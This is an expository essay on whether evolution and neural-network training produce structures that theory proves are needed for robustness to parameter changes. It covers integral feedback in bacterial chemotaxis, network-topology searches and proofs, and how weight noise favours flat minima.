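# Robustness to a system's own parameter changes in evolution and in neural network training

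## The question and the ideas it needs

Robustness to parameter changes is a system's ability to keep performing a function while its own constants change. A living cell's constants include reaction rates and how strongly one gene switches on another, and mutation alters them from generation to generation. In an artificial neural network, the constants are the weights, the numbers that multiply signals passing between units, which training alters at every step. Control engineers, biologists and machine-learning researchers have studied this robustness, with rather different results.

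The most relevant proofs from control theory and mathematical biology concern robust perfect adaptation (RPA), in which a circuit returns an output exactly to its set point after a lasting disturbance, without tuned parameters. The proofs show that any such circuit must contain integral feedback, meaning control by a signal that accumulates the error over time. Proofs of this type are necessity theorems, which show that every system that meets a stated condition must have a stated structure.

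Evolution and training come with no such guarantee. Mutation changes genes. Some training methods switch off random units (dropout), add random numbers to the weights (weight noise) or round the weights to a few allowed values (quantization), and even ordinary training moves the weights in noisy steps. Systems that break under these changes tend to lose out to systems that don't. If surviving changes to a system's own parameters provably requires a certain structure, does a process that keeps changing the parameters produce that structure?

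A necessity theorem may not apply to evolved or trained systems, because its condition is often strict: the function must survive exactly, for every parameter value in some range. Evolution and training mostly depend on average performance, so a system that does slightly worse after a parameter change is only slightly disadvantaged.

### Changes to the system, changes to its inputs

A parameter perturbation changes the system's own constants, while an input perturbation changes what the system receives or its surroundings. For a thermostat, a weakening spring in the sensor is a parameter perturbation and an opened window is an input perturbation. *Robustness* (Lesne, 2008), a review of how physicists and biologists use the word, lists this among the distinctions that any claim of robustness has to respect. It separately distinguishes changing a system's parameters from changing its constitution,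 for instance by deleting a node from a network. This second distinction is less sharp for neural networks, because switching a unit off has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Removing a unit is therefore also a drastic parameter perturbation.

In living things, robustness to mutation and robustness to noise often occur together. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, measured both in simulated networks of genes that regulate one another and found them highly correlated. They measured robustness to mutation as the fraction of a network's one-mutation neighbours that still work. One of their measures of robustness to noise was the chance that flipping one gene's starting state leaves the final pattern of gene activity unchanged. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness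 to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found a similar link in real yeast, where genes that buffer environmental or random change buffer mutations about equally well.

This makes the biological evidence harder to use. An organism may tolerate mutations mainly because its ancestors were selected to tolerate heat, hunger and molecular noise. To attribute a structure to parameter perturbations, we want a case where someone varied the perturbations and kept the environment constant.

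### Forced and favoured structure

A forced structure is one that every system meeting the condition must have. A favoured structure is one that a process makes more likely but not necessary. One working system that meets the condition but lacks the structure is enough to show that the structure isn't forced, though it could still be favoured if such exceptions are rare enough.

Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment that studies in theory what a goal-pursuing system is and must contain, care about robustness to parameter changes because they want to infer what is inside a trained system from the process that produced it. John Wentworth set out this programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He loosely defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will select for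 in a broad class of environments. Most existing selection theorems concern optimal behaviour. In a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he expected the key results to come from optima that are "broad", so that most small parameter changes do little harm, and "robust", so that small changes in the environment do little harm. He argues for breadth on the grounds that natural selection and gradient descent (training by small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how badly a network does its task) can hardly reach a design if all the designs close to it fail. He also wants conclusions about a system's internals, and in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) he gives no credit to a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a model of the world.

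A recent result in this programme illustrates forced structure. Older work in control theory had shown that an agent *can* act optimally by tracking its beliefs about a hidden state, but not that it must. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to address whether it must. For example, two histories may end in the same observation, with an event 75% likely after the first and 25% likely after the second. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average, whichever way it bets. An agent that remembers the difference can win three times in four. So on tests made of such pairs, any agent that wins more than half the time must distinguish at least some of the histories in memory.

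Nayebi's theorems vary the task but keep the agent's own parameters fixed, so they don't answer the question here. They do show that a necessity theorem need not assume perfect performance. Nayebi assumes only a low *average* shortfall from the best possible result, which is the sort of condition a training process might meet. The necessity is also relative to the tests, so an agent need not separate two states that no test tells apart.

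### Four questions for every case

Lesne's review has a simple rule at its centre. Calling something robust makes no sense until one has named the feature that persists and the perturbations it persists against, and one should add how much deviation counts as persisting. Applied to evolution and training, and with structure added at the end, the rule becomes four questions:

1. What does the process perturb?
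2. How large is the perturbation, and how varied?
3. Which function must survive, and how exactly?
4. What structure follows, and is it forced or favoured?

A single number cannot answer the second question. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness in a Model of the Segment Polarity Network*, a simulation study of genes that pattern an embryo, tested its networks in three ways. The first test flipped a single bit in one gene, which usually changed one or two parameters dramatically. The second multiplied each parameter by an independent random factor between 0.66 and 1.5. The third kept the parameters fixed and multiplied the starting amounts of two gene products by factors between 0.5 and 2. A network might pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "robust" is ambiguous unless the test is specified.

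The theorems and the processes are most likely to diverge on the third question, because a structure required for exact return to a set point may be only one of several ways to keep the average error small.

### What small random changes do to the loss

For small random changes to the weights there is a formula that answers much of this at once. Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the loss. Add to each weight its own random number u, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance s². For small changes, the loss at the new weights is approximately

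L(w + u) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢuᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives, which together make up a table called the Hessian. Now average over the noise. The slope terms vanish, because each uᵢ is as often positive as negative and averages to zero. The terms that mix two different weights vanish as well, because the random numbers are independent. Only the terms with i = j remain, and there the average of uᵢ² is s². Hence

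expected loss ≈ L(w) + (s²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the Hessian trace, which adds up the loss's curvature along each weight. Noise in the weights therefore acts like a penalty on curvature. If two settings of the weights have the same loss without noise, the one in the flatter region has the lower average loss with noise.

This approximation can be a good one in real networks. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of several fine-tuned networks 100 times and compared the average rise in loss with the value predicted from the trace. The two differed by less than 3%.

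The smallest example has two weights. Let the network compute output = a·b·x, with input x = 1 and target 1, so that the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is perfect: (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and so on along a curve. The second derivatives along a and b are b² and a², which makes the Hessian trace a² + b². Here one can also do the average exactly, and it comes to

(ab − 1)²/2 + s²(a² + b²)/2 + s⁴/2

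so the formula misses only the last term, which is 0.00005 when s = 0.1. The table gives the expected loss of three perfect pairs under that noise, and under two other kinds of noise for comparison.

| Pair (a, b) | Hessian trace | Noise of size 0.1 added to each weight | Each weight off by about 10% of itself | Noise of size 0.1 added to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
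| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

In the third column, the pair (10, 0.1) does about fifty times worse than (1, 1), although the two compute the same function for every x. This is because a multiplies any error in b, so when a is 10, an error of 0.1 in b shifts the output by one unit. *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2023) uses the same example without the factor of ½ and finds that the flattest perfect solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Added weight noise favours the balanced pair even though the task doesn't require balance. This is the simplest form of favoured structure.

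The last column shows why the distinction between parameters and inputs matters here. The three pairs respond identically to every input, so perturbing the input cannot separate them. A pressure that acts only through inputs and outputs therefore cannot affect how a system divides the computation between a and b, but a pressure on the weights can.

But the preference for flatness disappears if each weight changes by a percentage of itself, as the fourth column shows. A large weight then gets a large error and a small weight a small one, and the two effects cancel. The segment polarity simulation used noise of this kind, since it multiplied parameters by random factors. Training generates a different kind of noise through its random choice of examples. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) studied this noise in two-layer linear networks, which are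 closely related to the a·b example, and found that it led to flatter solutions for some data distributions and sharper ones for others. The claim that noise favours flatness therefore applies to independent noise of equal size in every weight, and whether it holds for other noise should be checked case by case.

The balanced pair also does not survive parameter changes in the theorems' sense, because at every perfect pair some tiny change in a or b moves the output off 1. An engineer who wanted exact survival would have to add something to the network, such as a feedback loop that measures the output and corrects it. Averaging over noise also moves the best solution slightly off target. At s = 0.1, the expected loss is lowest where a and b are both about 0.995 and the output is 0.99. In general, the best product is 1 − s². Once s reaches 1, the best pair is (0, 0), because the noise is then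 too large for the function to be worth keeping.

Some of this carries over to larger networks. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, derived the penalty for a linear network with two layers of weights. It is a sum of the layers' squared sizes, suitably scaled, which reduces to a² + b² in the example above. The pull towards a smaller product becomes a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, roughly those that pass signals through only a few independent channels. But when the width of a nonlinear network tends to infinity, noise in all the weights at once makes the variance explode, and they had to perturb one layer at a time to get a usable penalty. For products of two matrices, the flat solutions and the balanced ones coincide, but *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) points out that in longer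 products a flat minimum need not be balanced.

Modularity, a division into parts that have little to do with one another, is the structure Wentworth most hoped to get from broad optima. One of his arguments, all of which he calls hand-wavy, measures the width of an optimum by the determinant of the Hessian, which for two weights is H₁₁H₂₂ − H₁₂². The interaction term H₁₂ lowers the determinant, and Wentworth concludes that optima are broadest when interactions are small. This looks backwards. The area of the region where the loss stays below a given level is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so with H₁₁ and H₂₂ fixed, a stronger interaction makes the optimum *broader*. At (1, 1) in the example, all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, the determinant is zero, and the interaction creates the long valley of perfect pairs. The expected-loss formula doesn't support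 his conclusion either, since the interaction terms average out of it.

His other main argument, which does not depend on the determinant, is that if a part has many internal parameters and only a narrow interface to the rest, many changes inside it should leave the interface, and therefore the function, unchanged. This seems to be a good reason to expect modular systems to tolerate parameter changes, but it does not show that systems which tolerate them must be modular.

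## Bacterial chemotaxis: adaptation that survives changed protein levels

Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from a chemical. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, it depends on a small circuit with robust perfect adaptation. Biologists know the circuit's proteins well and can change how much of each one a cell makes, so they have changed the circuit's parameters and measured which of its properties persist.

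*E. coli* swims in smooth runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in random new directions. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, rises along its path. Runs towards the source therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source.

When the attractant rises and then stays high everywhere, the tumbling rate drops and then climbs back to its old value. If the rate stayed low, the cell would keep swimming straight long after conditions had stopped improving, and it could lower the rate only a little further in response to the next rise. According to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a textbook chapter, the steady tumbling rate is the same over more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

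This return to baseline shows robustness to an input. It is also robust to the cell's own parameters if it stays exact when the cell's protein levels change.

### The methylation loop

Each of the cell's receptors binds attractant and forms a complex with an enzyme, CheA. The complex switches between an active and an inactive state. In the active state, CheA attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which binds to the cell's motors and makes the cell tumble. The number of active complexes, called the activity, therefore sets the tumbling rate.

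Attractant makes a receptor less likely to be active. Methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptor, make it more likely to be active. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups and another, CheB, removes them. After a sudden rise in attractant, the loop works as follows:

1. Attractant binds to the receptors, the activity falls, and the cell tumbles less.
2. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. There are now fewer of these, so removal slows down.
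3. CheR was already working at full speed and goes on adding methyl groups at the same rate, so they accumulate.
4. The extra methyl groups make receptors active again, until removal has caught up with addition.

The rate of removal depends only on the activity, so it can match CheR's constant rate at only one level of activity, whatever the attractant concentration. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed this mechanism. In its simplest form, with A for the activity, it is

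rate of change of methylation = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A)

where V_R is CheR's constant rate, V_B is CheB's maximum rate, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum. Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

A* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R)

as long as V_B is larger than V_R. The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula. Neither do the constants for how tightly attractant binds or how much a methyl group raises the activity. Any of those could change, within limits, and the loop would bring the activity back to A*.

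But the steady activity does depend on V_R, V_B and K. With K = 1, V_B = 3 and V_R = 1, the activity settles at 0.5. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, V_R becomes 2 and the activity settles at 2, four times its previous value. The cell then tumbles at a different steady rate, but it still returns exactly to that new rate after every change in attractant.

### Fine-tuned adaptation

Earlier models used the same chemistry but needed carefully chosen constants. To see why, suppose CheB removed methyl groups from active and inactive receptors alike. The removal rate would then depend on the number of methylated receptors, and the balance with CheR would fix that number instead of the activity. If attractant halved each methylated receptor's chance of being active, the activity would halve and stay there. Restoring it would require the reaction rates to change with the attractant by exactly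 enough to double the number of methylated receptors. If the number rose by only 80%, the activity would stay 10% too low.

The compensation can work with the right constants, but a mutation that changed any of them would spoil it. *Modeling Escherichia coli chemotaxis*, a set of lecture notes, compares Barkai and Leibler's model with a fine-tuned one that Spiro, Parkinson and Othmer published in the same year. In the fine-tuned model, the receptor complex has twelve states, and adaptation is exact only for very specific constants.

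Barkai and Leibler tested their mechanism in a fuller model with nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They took a version that adapted almost perfectly and randomly altered its parameters to produce 6,157 new versions. When they changed all the parameters by a factor of two, over 80% of the altered versions stayed within 15% of perfect adaptation. When they changed one parameter at a time, most of the rate constants could change by several orders of magnitude with no significant effect. The adaptation time, about ten minutes in the original version, varied widely.

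This adaptation is impressive but not exact. Up to a fifth of the versions missed perfect adaptation by more than 15%, and Barkai and Leibler attribute such deviations to departures from the assumptions behind the simple loop. *Perfect and Near-Perfect Adaptation in a Model of Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Mello and Tu, 2003) later derived a full set of conditions for perfect adaptation in a model that covers the steps from attractant binding to the phosphorylation of CheY.

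The central assumption is that CheB acts only on active receptors. We can treat this as part of the circuit's structure or as one more rate constant, whose value happens to be zero. Suppose a mutation let CheB act on inactive receptors at 1% of the rate at which it acts on active ones, and suppose it removes methyl groups at a rate proportional to the number of receptors available. If attractant then cut each methylated receptor's chance of being active from a half to a quarter, activity would settle about 2% below its old value. If CheB acted on both kinds of receptor at the same rate, activity would halve and stay there, as in the case above. Exact adaptation survives changes in the constants that can vary in the model, but not a change in this one. Since a 1% leak lowers activity by only about 2%, natural selection might act only weakly against it.

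### The experiment

Barkai and Leibler suggested changing the amounts of the enzymes in real bacteria and measuring the precision of adaptation, the adaptation time and the steady tumbling rate. Two years later, they and two colleagues reported such an experiment in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (Alon, Surette and colleagues, 1999). They systematically varied the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins and measured how the bacteria responded and adapted to attractant. The adaptation time and the steady-state behaviour changed strongly with the protein levels, but the precision of adaptation did not.

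The result is convincing partly because the model had predicted both that precision would hold and that adaptation time would change. A circuit insensitive to everything would have failed that prediction, and so would a fine-tuned one. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reports that more CheR shortens the adaptation time in both experiments and models. However, Alon and colleagues changed only the amount of each protein in the cell. The leak calculation suggests that a mutation changing which receptors CheB acts on would reduce precision.

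Chance alone also makes protein levels differ between genetically identical cells, because each cell contains only a few copies of some chemotaxis proteins, including CheR. These cells were already known to differ in adaptation time and tumbling rate, although they all adapted. When Barkai and Leibler varied CheR between 100 and 300 molecules per cell in their model, these two properties varied together, as they do in real bacteria.

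Barkai and Leibler argue that a robust mechanism helps explain how bacteria tolerate genetic differences, and adaptation does occur in a wide variety of bacterial populations. But random variation in protein numbers would favour the same loop even if mutations were rare, so here too the tolerance of mutations may be a by-product of selection for tolerating that variation.

### Integral feedback

Control engineers had long used the same arrangement. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral feedback is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. The error here is the difference between the activity and A*. While the activity is below A*, methyl groups accumulate, and while it is above A*, they come off. The methylation level is therefore a running total of past errors, and it can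 stop changing only when the error is zero. (In the equation above, the quantity that accumulates is not quite the error but a function of it with the opposite sign. For small errors the two are proportional.)

Yi and colleagues also made the stronger claim that some form of integral control is *necessary* to implement perfect adaptation robustly. If they are right, a cell that must adapt exactly without tuned constants needs a mechanism for integral control, such as the methylation loop.

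A bacterium also has another reason to have such a loop. To find food by swimming, it needs to detect whether the concentration of attractant is rising or falling. Integral feedback makes this possible because the activity departs from its baseline only while the concentration is changing or has recently changed. *Optimal Noise Filtering* describes the circuit as a differentiator (a device whose output follows the rate of change of its input) combined with a filter that removes fast noise. It suggests that robust perfect adaptation can be seen as a consequence of robust sensing of change over time. On this view, the need to sense change favours the loop, and tolerance of altered protein levels is a by-product.

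### A search through 16,038 networks

*E. coli* has only one such circuit, and other designs might do the same job. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, searched for them by computer. In their three-enzyme networks, A receives the input, C provides the output, and B can play any role. Each of the nine possible links, including those from an enzyme to itself, can be activating, inhibiting or absent, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. In 3,645 of them no path leads from the input to the output, which leaves 16,038.

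Ma and colleagues gave each network 10,000 random parameter sets, making about 160 million circuits in all. They then raised the input by 20% and kept it there. A circuit passed if its output changed by more than 20% at first and then settled within 2% of where it started. The first condition excludes circuits whose output stays steady only because they don't respond to the input. Only 0.01% of the circuits passed. A network counted as robust if more than 10 of its 10,000 parameter sets passed, and 395 networks did.

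All 395 contained at least one of two designs:

- **A negative feedback loop with a buffer.** In the simplest example C activates B, and B inhibits C. The enzymes that act on B are saturated, meaning that they work at full speed however much B there is, so B stops changing only when C is at one particular level. This is integral feedback. One of the simplest networks of this type is equivalent to the chemotaxis model, with the methylation level in the role of B.
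- **An incoherent feedforward loop with a proportioner.** A activates C directly, but it also activates B, which inhibits C. If B is always proportional to A, a larger input increases the activation and the inhibition by the same factor, and C returns to its old level.

Ma and colleagues assigned 166 of the networks to the feedback class and 229 to the feedforward class. Feedback alone was not enough. Of the 16,038 networks, 11,070 contain a negative feedback loop, and most of those failed.

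The two designs respond differently when a parameter changes while the circuit is running. Suppose the link from A to C becomes 10% stronger. In the feedback design, B adjusts until C returns to its old level, because that level depends only on the constants of the reactions that act on B. In the feedforward design, nothing corrects the change, so C settles at a new level, though it still adapts to later changes in the input. Ma and colleagues could not see this difference because they changed only the input while each circuit ran.

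In their simulations, the feedforward class consistently performed better than the feedback class, yet they knew of no clear case of a living system that relied on it for good adaptation. They suggest that cooperative reactions, in which an enzyme's rate responds more steeply than in their equations, help the feedback design and spoil the proportionality that the feedforward design needs. Feedback's ability to correct for changed constants could be a further advantage.

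The feedforward design also seems to be a counterexample to the claim that integral feedback is necessary, since its output doesn't have to feed back into the rest of the circuit. In *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, a commentary on the search, Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009) write more cautiously that such loops lack apparent feedback "at first glance". The general proofs address whether these loops contain a hidden integrator.

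### A share of parameter space

The search measured the share of sampled parameter sets that worked for each network, and every share was small. The threshold for "robust" was just over 0.1% of the sets. The best network among Ma and colleagues' illustrative examples worked with 133 of 10,000 sets.

This is compatible with the 80% in Barkai and Leibler's simulation because the two numbers measure different things. Barkai and Leibler started with a working circuit and changed its constants by a factor of two. Ma and colleagues started without a working circuit and drew rate constants from a hundredfold range and Michaelis constants (the K in CheB's equation is one) from a 100,000-fold range. Most of those draws don't meet the conditions that the designs need, such as saturated enzymes in the feedback loop. These conditions do restrict the parameters, but they are much looser than fine-tuning,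 because a constant only has to be small enough, not match an exact value.

Sampling also cannot rule out other designs. A network with nine links has at least 20 parameters. Even if each parameter could only be high or low, there would be more than a million combinations, and 10,000 samples would cover at most 1% of them. Sampling could easily miss a network that adapts only in a small region, or find too few successes for it to meet the threshold. Artyukhin and colleagues estimated that the sampling covered less than 4% of the total parameter space. A later search with a different method, in *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data*, found 31 of the 395 networks, all within the same two classes. But that method is biased toward simple networks, so its results are weak evidence about whether complicated exceptions exist.

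Besides sampling, Ma and colleagues analysed the steady-state equations of three-enzyme networks directly and found the same two routes to perfect adaptation without fine-tuning. This analysis uses a linear approximation around a steady state, so it covers only small changes in the input. Artyukhin and colleagues warn that it may miss how nonlinear networks behave further from that state.

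## The proofs that robust adaptation requires a particular structure

A proof rules out the rare exceptions that a search through samples could miss, as long as its assumptions hold. Control theorists and mathematical biologists have proved what adapting networks of any size must contain. The proofs rest on one step, which infers a network's structure from the fact that its adaptation survives parameter changes.

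### From a region of parameters to an identity

For any circuit, an algebraic expression in its constants gives how much the steady output moves when the disturbance changes slightly. Exact adaptation requires this expression to be zero. It may be zero only because the constants happen to have the right values. For example, ab − c is zero at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6, but changing c to 6.1 makes it −0.1.

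The expression cannot be zero by coincidence throughout an open set of parameters, meaning a region in which every constant can vary a little in either direction independently of the others. Suppose it is zero throughout such a region. With all the constants but one fixed, the expression is a polynomial in the remaining constant, and it is zero at infinitely many points in an interval. A polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere, so the expression must be zero for every value of that constant. Repeating this for the other constants shows that it is zero everywhere. The argument also works for ratios of polynomials, which include most of the rate equations in this field. The expression is therefore zero because of its form, which depends on which parts of the circuit act on which.

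In a small example, y is the output, u is a control signal and d is a lasting disturbance:

dy/dt = d + u − g·y

du/dt = k·(r − y) − m·u

The output decays at rate g. The control signal rises while y is below the set point r and falls while y is above it, with a strength k called the gain. It also leaks away at rate m. Setting both rates of change to zero gives

y = (k·r + m·d)/(k + m·g)

so each unit of disturbance moves the steady output by m/(k + m·g). With m = 0 this is zero, and y settles at r for every d and for all positive values of k and g. The control signal then accumulates the error and nothing else, which makes it an integrator. The table gives the steady output with and without a leak when g = r = 1.

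| Leak m | Gain k | y when d = 0 | y when d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.364 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.990 | 1.040 |

An engineer could also measure the disturbance and subtract it, by setting u = g·r − c·d. This is feedforward, because the correction is computed from the disturbance and not from the output. The output y then settles at r + (1 − c)·d/g, which equals r for every d only if c is exactly 1, so no open set of values of c works. For example, at c = 0.9 and d = 5, the output is 1.5.

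The requirement m = 0 is just as exact as c = 1. If m could vary along with k and g, no open set of parameters would give exact adaptation in the feedback circuit either. Like CheB's zero rate on inactive receptors, the zero leak can be counted as a parameter value or as part of the structure. In the proofs, it is structure, and only the constants of the reactions that are present vary. Whether this is reasonable depends on the kind of perturbation. A mutation that changes an enzyme's speed does not add a missing reaction. Adding random numbers to every weight of a neural network does turn zero weights into small non-zero ones, although it does not create connections that the network lacks.

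### Opposers and balancers

Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, apply this reasoning to a network with n nodes, usually molecules. They start from a table J, which lists how strongly each node's rate of change depends on each node's level. Deleting the row of the node that receives the input and the column of the output node leaves a smaller table M. Adaptation then requires

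det(M) = 0 and det(J) ≠ 0

and they call the first condition the RPA equation. In the example circuit, J has the rows (−g, 1) and (−k, −m). Deleting the first row and the first column leaves only −m, so the RPA equation is m = 0. The constants k and g do not appear in it.

The equation can be much longer for larger networks, with up to 362,880 terms for ten nodes. But the terms have to vanish in groups, and Araujo and Liotta show that only two kinds of group are possible.

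One kind consists of a single term that is zero because it contains a node whose rate of change does not depend on its own level. Such a node is an *opposer*, and u is one when m = 0. An opposer must be part of a feedback loop because every term of det(J) includes each node, either through the node's dependence on itself or through a loop that passes through it. If a node had neither, det(J) would be zero, which the second condition forbids.

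The other kind consists of several non-zero terms that cancel. This needs at least two routes from input to output. Suppose D follows the input and acts on C both directly and through B:

dB/dt = p·D − q·B

dC/dt = s·D − t·B·C

B settles at p·D/q and C settles at s·q/(p·t), so C's steady level does not depend on D. The RPA equation has two terms here, q·s and −p·t·C, which cancel at the steady state whatever the four constants are. No coefficient has to match another, because B removes C in proportion to C's own level. In effect, the circuit divides D by B, whereas the engineer's feedforward used subtraction. B is a *balancer*, and C, where the two routes meet, is a *connector*.

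The earlier search by Ma and colleagues left open whether feedforward loops like this one are an exception to the rule that robust adaptation needs an integral. They are not. Write C* for the level at which C settles, and consider the combination z = p·C − s·B. The two equations give

dz/dt = p·t·B·(C* − C)

so z accumulates the error, weighted by a positive factor, and can stop changing only when C = C*. But z is not the level of any molecule, and D, which drives the circuit, receives nothing back from C. Araujo and Liotta likewise conclude that adapting networks use two distinct types of integral control. The forced structure is an integral, and a loop in the wiring diagram is only one way to get it.

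The balancing circuit also requires that C not decay by itself. If it did so at a rate w = 0.1, and the other constants were all 1, C would settle at D/(D + 0.1), which is 0.909 at D = 1 and 0.980 at D = 5.

A large network can combine many of these modules, provided that every route from input to output passes through an opposer or a balancer. A network in which the two kinds work together needs at least five nodes, so the three-node search could not have found one. The buffers and proportioners it found are the simplest opposers and balancers, respectively. If one node is both input and output, only opposers work, because balancers need separate routes.

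The modules are necessary but not sufficient, because a network can have them and still oscillate or diverge. A later letter, *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures* (Araujo and Liotta, 2023), gives the scope as networks with a single input and a single output, subject to constant disturbances, "under the assumption of stability". It responds to *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* (Bhattacharya, Raman and Tangirala, 2022), which derived a matching condition for the linearised network and combined it with a requirement that the system be stable. The two groups disagree partly about where the zero comes from. Araujo and Liotta insist that an opposer's zero generally comes from the form of its reactions, not from special parameter values. They concede that in Ma and colleagues' circuits the zero appears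 only in the limit where certain Michaelis constants vanish, and smaller constants bring the output closer to its set point. Those circuits adapt "almost" perfectly, which is enough to pass a 2% test but doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

### When the rate laws can change too

Araujo and Liotta consider a disturbance that enters at one node, but a temperature change or a shortage of resources alters many reaction rates at once. *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, by Gupta and Khammash (2022), therefore considers perturbations of the rate constants. It characterises networks in which the set point of one output depends on as few rate constants as possible, as Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023) explain in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*.

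In antithetic control, for example, the cell makes one molecule at a constant rate a and another at a rate b·y, where y is the output, and the two molecules inactivate each other in pairs. Pairing removes one of each, so it doesn't affect the difference between their amounts, which changes at the rate a − b·y. This difference is an integrator, so y can only settle at a/b. Every other constant, including the speed of pairing, can change without moving the set point, if the circuit stays stable. But even maximal robustness leaves the output dependent on a few constants, here a and b, so a 10% rise in a raises y by 10%.

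Hirono and colleagues go further and ask which quantities, anywhere in a network, are unaffected by a change in a given parameter. They use subnetworks called buffering structures to answer this. A subnetwork is a buffering structure if it includes every reaction that uses one of its molecules as a starting material and if an integer calculated from its wiring is zero. After a parameter inside it changes, the levels and reaction rates outside it return exactly to their old values. In the two-variable circuit with m = 0, for instance, a change in g alters the steady level of u but not that of y.

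Earlier work had shown that buffering structures are sufficient for adaptation. Hirono and colleagues prove the converse for adaptation that doesn't depend on the detailed rate laws. They show that each such adaptation property, for a single parameter, corresponds to exactly one buffering structure with some added labels. They also construct the integrators that produce the adaptation.

The stronger requirement on the rate laws matters because crowding inside cells can break mass action, the usual assumption that a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the concentrations of its starting materials. The balancing circuit above is sensitive to such a change. If B were made at a rate proportional to D^1.1 instead of D, a fivefold rise in D would lower C by about 15%. Hirono and colleagues find that many of the ways to adapt under mass action no longer work once the rate laws can deviate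 from it.

They suggest that evolution would have reason to select mechanisms that work for any rate law. This is a plausible hypothesis, but adaptation may also arise without selection for it. *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2026) considers connected reaction systems that exchange at least one substance with their surroundings and have detailed balance, a condition that ties each reaction's rate to that of its reverse. It proves that at least one substance in such a system adapts unless the parameters are fine-tuned. Finding robust adaptation in a chemical system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that mutation or anything else selected for it.

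### Leaks in living cells

A protein that acts as an integrator must not disappear in proportion to its own amount, but proteins in cells commonly do. According to *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers*, the protein can integrate if the enzyme that destroys it is scarce and saturated, because the enzyme then removes it at a constant rate. If the enzyme is abundant, removal is proportional to the protein's level, which is the term m·u in the example. Growth has the same effect, since a cell that doubles its volume halves the concentration of everything it has stopped making.

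In the simplest model in *Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response*, cells exposed to hydrogen peroxide make antioxidants that remove it. Because growth dilutes the antioxidants, the peroxide inside the cell settles at a level proportional to the level outside. Without dilution, it would settle at zero for any level outside.

Synthetic biologists face this problem when they build controllers. *Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells* describes circuits on DNA that the cells carry only temporarily. As the cells dilute the DNA, they make less of the circuit's proteins, the enzymes leave the saturated range that integral control needs, and regulation gets worse. Some models still regulate exactly despite dilution. In *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations*, Ruoff, Agafonov and colleagues (2019) simulated feedback controllers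 that returned a compound precisely to its set point after stepwise changes in cell volume. A growing cell is a harder test than a step followed by constant conditions, because its volume changes continually.

Real proteins also bind to one another, and the equations behind many adaptation models ignore the bound pairs. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo (2023), in *Protein–protein complexes can undermine ultrasensitivity-dependent biological adaptation*, included these pairs in a two-protein version of Ma and colleagues' feedback design. Across 300,000 parameter sets spanning several orders of magnitude, the free active form of the output protein never held the set point. For some parameter sets, the total of the free form and the form bound to the second protein did hold it, but over a smaller range of inputs than the simplified model predicts. If the next step in a pathway responds only to the free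 form, this adaptation is no use to the cell. The theorem is still true, but the simplified models assume that there is no bound protein, which is not the case in cells.

### High gain as a substitute

The leaky circuit nevertheless regulates quite well if k is large. Rearranging its steady state gives the error as

y − r = (d − g·r)/(g + k/m)

A feedback controller without memory, which sets u = K·(r − y), has the same steady-state error as a leaky integrator, with K in place of k/m. At steady state, a leaky integrator is therefore equivalent to strong feedback, and a perfect integrator is the limit as the feedback strength becomes infinite. There is no threshold between the two at which a new structure appears. A process that rewards small errors can increase k or reduce m, and each such change reduces the error a little, even if m never reaches 0.

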